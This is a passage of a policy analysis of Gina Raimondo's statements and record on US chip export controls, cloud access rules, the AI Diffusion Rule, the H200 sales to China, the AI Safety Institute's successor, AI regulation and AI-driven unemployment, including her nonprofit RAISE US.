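A related objection is that controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their best competitor. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* described China's response as an "all-out effort" to develop its own chips. Raimondo replied that China would do so anyway. She told the forum that if American companies were no longer selling to China in ten years, it would be because "China is designing you out".

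IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) later gave some support to her answer, arguing that American sales would do little to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency because Beijing can require its companies to buy domestic chips. But that argument applies more to the government's plans than to private companies, which had preferred Nvidia chips when they could get them. Patel and colleagues reported that by November 2023 several large Chinese technology companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip whose performance fell between the A100 and the H100. China would probably have pursued its own chips without the controls, but the controls brought Huawei customers sooner.

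### Chinese customers in American data centres

Developers can train a model on chips rented over the internet from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The chips stay in the United States, so the export limits did not stop Chinese firms from using them. The October 2023 rule left this gap open, although BIS asked for advice on closing it.

On 26 January 2024, Raimondo told Reuters that the government was trying to deny China the computing power to train its own models, but asked "what good is that if they go around that to use our cloud". Her department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and certify their compliance every year (Reuters' *Eying China, US proposes ‘know your customer’ cloud computing requirements*). At a Hoover Institution event that day, she said companies would have to report whenever a foreign customer used their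 cloud to train a large language model, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*.

The reporting requirement would have covered a French university as well as a Chinese military contractor. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said it could discourage international collaboration and called the order it was based on, Biden's executive order on AI, "illegal". Raimondo said cloud companies should bear the burden of knowing who was training the biggest models. She said the government's use of the information "depends on what we find".

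Collecting information first was reasonable, since officials did not know how much training Chinese companies were doing this way. But it fell well short of the aim she had given Bloomberg in an earlier interview, to "shut down every avenue" by which China could train models or get access to American ones (TechHQ's *Biden weighs blocking China’s access to US cloud tech, fearing AI advancement*). The proposal did not become a final rule before she left office. It also applied only to American providers, so a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips from a foreign-owned data centre in, say, Malaysia.

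### The *60 Minutes* interview

In April 2024 Raimondo appeared on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, where Lesley Stahl asked her about the phone Huawei had released during her visit to China. Six months earlier she had called the reports about it "incredibly disturbing", but now she said the phone showed that "the export controls are working", because its chip was "years behind what we have in the United States". She added that America had "out-innovated China". When Stahl asked whether by "we" she meant Taiwan, Raimondo replied, "Fair" (CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024)).

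Huawei's chip was indeed years behind the best that American companies could buy from Taiwan, but China had been behind before the controls existed, so the gap does not show that they were working. China had also advanced further than the controls were meant to allow, which is a better test of them. The 2022 rule restricted equipment for Chinese factories making advanced processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and Huawei's chip was at seven. *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'* (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024) described the chip as generations ahead of where Washington had hoped to stop China. The controls may still have made such chips scarcer and more expensive, but Raimondo gave no figures for that.

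She was more candid about Russia. Stahl said the Russians were getting around the ban on chips and probably doing better in the war as a result. "You are right in what you say," Raimondo answered, but she insisted that the controls had made the war harder for Russia. She was claiming only that the controls hindered Russia, and by the end of the year she was describing the controls on China in much the same way.

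### "A fool's errand"

On 2 December 2024 BIS announced another round of controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also put restrictions on 140 more Chinese entities. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Raimondo that there was "no national security justification" for the loopholes in the rules, and questioned whether the chip industry had too much influence over BIS (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (2024)).

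Three weeks later, The Wall Street Journal published an interview in which she said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS and Science Act "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch (2024), *Raimondo*). The article's opening went further and attributed to her, in the reporters' words, the view that the controls had not held back China's progress. Nenni, in *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a ‘Fool’s Errand’*, reproduced a longer version, in which she still considered controls important but called them "speed bumps". "The only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them," she said.

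In January 2025, Raimondo told Kai Ryssdal in Marketplace's *Outgoing Commerce chief* that there was "no doubt" the export controls had "meaningfully slowed" China's progress in making leading-edge semiconductors. She compared the controls to tugging on a competitor's shirt in a race. "But fundamentally, you have to outrun them," she said, by which she meant more research, investment and new companies.

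Raimondo put investment first at MIT in 2022 and before Congress in September 2023. She did so again in December 2023, the month of the Reagan speech, when she told NPR that the CHIPS Act was her "offensive strategy" and "the most important thing we can do", and that the goal was to "run faster than China" (Michigan Public's *The U.S. supports China's growth if it 'plays by the rules'*).

Raimondo came to expect less from the controls. At the Reagan forum, she presented denying China the best technology as the way America would prevent it from catching up. A year later, she described it as a way to slow China down while America did something more important. Her phrase "fool's errand" is also hard to reconcile with her September 2023 statement that "we do want to hold back their military". She probably meant that controls could not win the competition by themselves, but that is a much weaker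 claim than the one she made. She also had a reason to stress investment at the time, since Donald Trump had called the CHIPS Act deal "so bad" and was about to take office.

The controls can be worthwhile as a delay, because a year in which Chinese developers cannot get enough chips is valuable if America uses it well. But Raimondo never said how long the delay was or how much lost revenue it was worth, and a future secretary would need to know both to decide where to set the threshold.

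### The AI Diffusion Rule

Raimondo's department issued its broadest chip controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before she left office. Earlier rules had concentrated on China and other countries of concern, but this one covered the whole world and divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Most other countries faced a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, but could obtain more if they or their data-centre operators met security conditions. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

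When she announced the rule, Raimondo argued that the United States led the world in AI and had to keep that lead. She said the rule would keep the technology from adversaries while letting partners share its benefits. The case for making the rule worldwide is that China can get around controls on direct sales if it can obtain chips through a third country or rent them there.

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, attacked the rule the same day, complaining that the administration had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret. He argued that the rule would give the US government control over how American companies sold ordinary computing technology around the world, and that it would weaken America's lead without improving its security.

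Responding to the industry's complaints in the Marketplace interview, Raimondo said controls should be "as narrow as possible, only as broad as we need to be", and that there was no substitute for talking to companies about "where to draw the cut line". But she was comfortable annoying them, saying, "Their job is to make money. My job is to protect America's national security."

It is hard to call the rule narrow, since it capped sales to well over a hundred countries largely because of what one of them might do. The capped countries included India and Poland, neither of which was an adversary. Nvidia's warning about lost markets was weaker in the short term than it sounded. IFP later estimated that China's output of AI chips in 2025 would be only 1 to 4 percent of America's, so countries that reached their caps could not have found many Chinese chips to buy instead. The danger was more serious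 over ten years, because a cap gives a country a lasting reason to look for another supplier.

The rule gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the caps never came into force. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

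## Statements since leaving office, 2025 and 2026

After leaving office, Raimondo became a distinguished fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, and co-chaired its task force on economic security. The other co-chairs were Justin Muzinich, a Treasury official in Trump's first term, and Jim Taiclet, the head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. Their report covered AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. They recommended more manufacturing at home, more secure supplies of minerals, and an economic security centre in the Commerce Department.

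At the launch on 13 November 2025, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Task Force Report*, Raimondo said the United States was "winning" and ahead of China in AI. She also pointed out that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chip in Arizona, the kind of result she had wanted from the CHIPS Act.

### The H20 and security "for sale"

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to fit under Raimondo's thresholds. It allowed the sales again in July, a decision that Howard Lutnick, her successor as commerce secretary, linked to a trade agreement. In August, the administration arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue, according to Fortune (2025).

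At the CFR event, Carmem Domingues, a former White House AI adviser, asked about the argument that selling H20s would slow China's development of its own chips. Raimondo replied that trying to beat China by holding it back was "not a winning strategy", a milder version of her "fool's errand" remark. But she also said that "America's national security should never be for sale", and she still wanted to deny China the most advanced American technology that it lacked and its military would use.

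She did not mention the 15 percent payment to the Treasury, though the phrase fits it well. The payment does not make the H20 safer if the chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, and there is no security reason to restrict a harmless chip. Derek Scissors, a specialist on China's economy, had made a similar objection in Fortune, comparing the arrangement to cutting the defence budget.

Raimondo did not directly answer the point about China's chip industry, but Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under her, did in an interview with The Wire China. He said Chinese companies would use American products only until they could make their own. He also rejected the idea that chip sales keep China on an American "stack" (the layers of hardware and software beneath an AI product), because he considered a Chinese model running on American chips to be a Chinese stack.

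In McKinsey's interview *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, Raimondo said export controls had to be "precision strikes" on the most sophisticated chips and the equipment for making them. She said she had always told Biden, "We want the world to run on American AI rails," meaning American data centres, models and chips. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in April 2025 or later because it discusses triple-digit tariffs.

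This is a reasonable aim, but her own department had worked against it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to most of the world, including many countries she presumably wanted on those rails. She told the CFR audience that controls should not be too broad, because lost revenue hurts American companies. She also said she was "certain we didn't get it right every time", but did not say which decisions she meant.

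### From the H20 to the H200

PBS News reported that in December 2025 Trump announced Nvidia could sell China the H200, but not the newer Blackwell or forthcoming Rubin chips. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, and nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. Under a rule issued in January 2026, BIS would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it would deny them. According to Newsday, the rule required an outside review of the chips, prohibited military use and limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

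Raimondo does not appear to have commented publicly on the H200 decision, and her other statements could support either side. She told McKinsey that controls should cover "only the most sophisticated chips", which might exclude a chip one generation old. At CFR, however, she said she wanted to deny China technology that it did not have. That standard implies opposing the sale, because the H200 was better than any AI chip China had ever been able to buy or make, according to Chris McGuire, another CFR fellow (reported in The National, 2025).

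Raimondo had herself accepted part of the argument for selling chips to China. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that exports would take money from Chinese competitors and pay for research into the next generation of American chips. ITIF objected only to the government's planned 25 percent fee, because it would reduce those benefits. Matt Pottinger, a White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, told Congress that the administration was on the "wrong track", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

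BIS approved far more chips than China received. By 11 May 2026 it had granted licences for 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon says both have ties to the Chinese military. Raimondo would probably put little trust in the ban on military use, since she said again at CFR that the Chinese military could take whatever companies developed.

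In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). CSIS's *Export Controls* attributed this to restrictions by the US and Chinese governments. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chip to China.

The administration also tried to close the gap that Raimondo's 2024 cloud proposal had left for foreign-owned data centres. On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the rule gave Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers would face extra safeguards.

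Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China's remote access "has been curtailed" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. His claim about remote access was premature, because the rule on overseas data centres takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). That would be in mid-February 2027. In early December 2026, companies could still seek licences to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia was not shipping any.

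### Who is ahead

Raimondo was less confident about the American lead by the summer of 2026. In One Decision's *US-China AI Race (ft Gina Raimondo), Kyiv Shakeup, Kash to Moscow* (2026), a podcast episode released on 30 July, her overall answer on which country was ahead was "I don't know. It's complicated." She said the "easy answer" was the United States, because it had better chips and more capable models, but that China was "way ahead" on adoption, which she called diffusion. She also said America lacked a people strategy and an allies strategy.

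Recent measurements support the view that the United States is ahead of China in AI, although its lead in models is short. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone could download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models were further behind in hacking ability. Neither comparison includes models that American companies have built but not released, so the real lead may be longer.

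The gap in computing is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, but Epoch also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

China trails America by only a few months despite having much less computing power. This may be partly because Chinese developers rent chips abroad, which a count of data centres in China does not include. They can also learn from published American research and train on the output of American models. Chip controls may still have worked, since the gap might have been shorter without them. But the figures support Raimondo's view that controls alone will not keep America ahead.

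Her claim about adoption is harder to check because she gave no figures. It also covered both how much people use AI within the country and whose technology the rest of the world installs. On the second, she pointed to Huawei, which she said had won the race to build mobile networks in poorer countries. She feared that the same was happening with AI, and that America would be less safe if Africa, Latin America and half of Europe depended on Chinese systems.

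### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The testing institute Raimondo created survived Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order, but its future soon looked doubtful. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In February 2025, after reports of planned cuts at NIST, Meyer (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for" in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

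On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to CIO Dive, he complained that officials had long passed off "censorship and regulations" as national security, and he promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

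Ted Cruz had made much the same complaints in 2024. They fitted the institute poorly both times, because it had no regulatory powers. Lutnick then told CAISI to study "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Cybersecurity and biosecurity were already central to its work. He also wanted it to look for foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries.

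By May 2026 the administration was considering policies broadly similar to the Biden-era policies it had criticised, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its evaluations. In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

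The body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it had no permanent leader, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This raised concerns about its independence.

Raimondo does not appear to have defended the institute in public since she left office. She may have decided that a Democrat's support would not help it, or she may have moved on to other work. She also has not said publicly whether the institute's successor is doing what she intended.

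### Regulation "ASAP"

Raimondo called for AI regulation in the One Decision interview. Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, compared the problem to nuclear disarmament and worried that Washington and Beijing were not discussing common rules. Raimondo agreed with the comparison. "We need regulations ASAP," she said, adding that the two governments should agree on rules for safety, cybersecurity and bioterrorism.

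She thought China wanted this too, because it had no interest in helping terrorists carry out a biological attack. She said the Biden administration had started the work and that she believed the Trump administration was continuing it, though too slowly. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement limited what companies could build or release.

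Earlier in the interview, however, Raimondo had said that friends who were experts in bioterrorism and cybersecurity had told her the only real protection was to have more capable technology than the attacker. She concluded, "We gotta be in it to win it."

That advice makes most sense in cybersecurity, where a defender with a better model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them. It is less convincing in biology, where a better model may help design a vaccine but people still have to make and distribute it. A lead over China also offers limited protection against terrorists if they can download a model that is only months behind the best.

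Regulating AI is compatible with staying ahead of China if the rules are narrow. The United States and China could both require developers to stop their models from helping with biological weapons while still competing on everything else. A rule that delayed the release of the most capable models would make it harder to stay ahead, unless China followed it too. Raimondo told McKinsey that government and industry bodies had to act because "no company will unilaterally slow down". The same reasoning applies to countries, so an agreement with China is more important than she suggested. She did not say what the regulations should contain or how either side would check compliance.

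### The unemployment forecast

Most of Raimondo's work since June 2026 has been about jobs. She told McKinsey that if AI advanced at its current rate without a plan for workers, "we will get 10 to 15 percent unemployment", along with social unrest, political violence and a weaker democracy. By comparison, American unemployment peaked at 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis and at almost 15 percent in April 2020.

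She gave no model or timetable for the figure. On One Decision she said that new industries would probably appear in five or ten years but that the job losses would come first. Her example was a 50-year-old who had spent 25 years in a call centre and was too young to retire.

The Boston Consulting Group said AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years, according to Fortune's *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (2026). That is roughly 15 percent of the labour force of about 170 million people. But unemployment would rise by that much only if everyone who lost a job kept looking without finding another, and if AI created no new work. Her forecast is possible if the losses come quickly, but it is close to a worst case.

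Several economists have expected a much smaller effect. Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that AI might displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers but would raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point during the transition, because most would find other jobs. Two months later, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the labour market since the release of ChatGPT. Both studies are weak evidence about future effects because they predate the 2026 models, which can do far more office work without help.

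Raimondo has suggested that entry-level jobs may suffer most from AI, and some early evidence supports this. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones.

### RAISE US

On 25 June 2026 Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help workers through the change. Raimondo is its chief executive. Its advisory board includes Brynjolfsson, the economist David Autor, and Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions. The group began with more than $500 million and partnerships with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah.

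It plans to test programmes that retrain workers, encourage companies to move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them, and support people between jobs. On One Decision, Raimondo also mentioned wage insurance, which typically replaces part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job. She considered ordinary unemployment insurance inadequate because it lasts only a few months.

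AI companies provide much of the group's funding. Its first backers included Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon. By late October, commitments from Google, Apple and others had brought the total to more than $735 million, towards a goal of $1 billion, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026). The group does not disclose how much each donor gives.

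Funders with so much at stake could influence which solutions the group considers. Retraining suits an AI company better than a tax on its profits or a limit on how fast it can sell its products. At the launch, Raimondo said RAISE US was not planning to enter the national tax debate (Chalfant, 2026, *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*), although Fortune reported that it was exploring changes to corporate taxes that would keep people working. Speaking for herself, she also opposed government stakes in AI companies and said the idea sounded like socialism. The money gives her a reason to avoid proposals her donors would dislike, but there is no sign that it changed her views, since she was already calling for education to be restructured when she spoke in San Francisco in 2024.

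### Job fears and competition with China

Raimondo argued on One Decision that Americans' fear of losing their jobs to AI weakens the United States in its competition with China. She said this fear leads people to avoid AI, which in turn makes companies slow to use it. Because products improve as more people use them, she reasoned, a country that adopts AI slowly will eventually fall behind even if it starts with better models. She concluded that the United States could not lead until the public saw "a credible plan for a jobs transition".

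In 2024, Raimondo argued for safety testing by saying that safety would produce trust and trust would produce adoption. She now makes the same kind of argument with job security in place of safety. Job security would probably do more to build trust, because many more people worry about their jobs than follow the results of model evaluations.

Even so, workers' fear does not necessarily stop employers from adopting AI, because a company that expects AI to replace staff has a financial reason to adopt it quickly. The fear may matter more in politics, where it can add to opposition to the data centres that AI needs. Raimondo told Chalfant that this opposition was "growing by the day", and she attributed much of the public's anxiety to job security. On One Decision she also mentioned electricity prices, which a retraining programme would not lower.

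Her comparison with China was weaker. She said that Beijing kept people calm by offering them various kinds of security, but added that whether it delivered them was "another matter". If promises are enough to keep people calm, America may need a persuasive politician more than a new workforce system. Her plan could also succeed in speeding up adoption and so bring the job losses forward, before the retraining programmes are large enough to cope.

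RAISE US's $735 million can test ideas, but only governments or employers could pay for them nationally. Ten percent unemployment would mean about 17 million people out of work, and the money would come to about $43 for each of them. At Harvard on 18 November 2026, Raimondo said she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would act before a massive crisis, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

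She was working with states instead. One plan, with Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, would help fund a year of service for entry-level workers in fields such as health care and teaching. When someone at the event asked how to reconcile the threat to jobs with historically low unemployment, Holcomb answered that the statistics hid AI's effect and that "one report doesn't make a full story". That caution is fair for a single month's figures, but if the forecast is right, the effect should eventually appear in the statistics.
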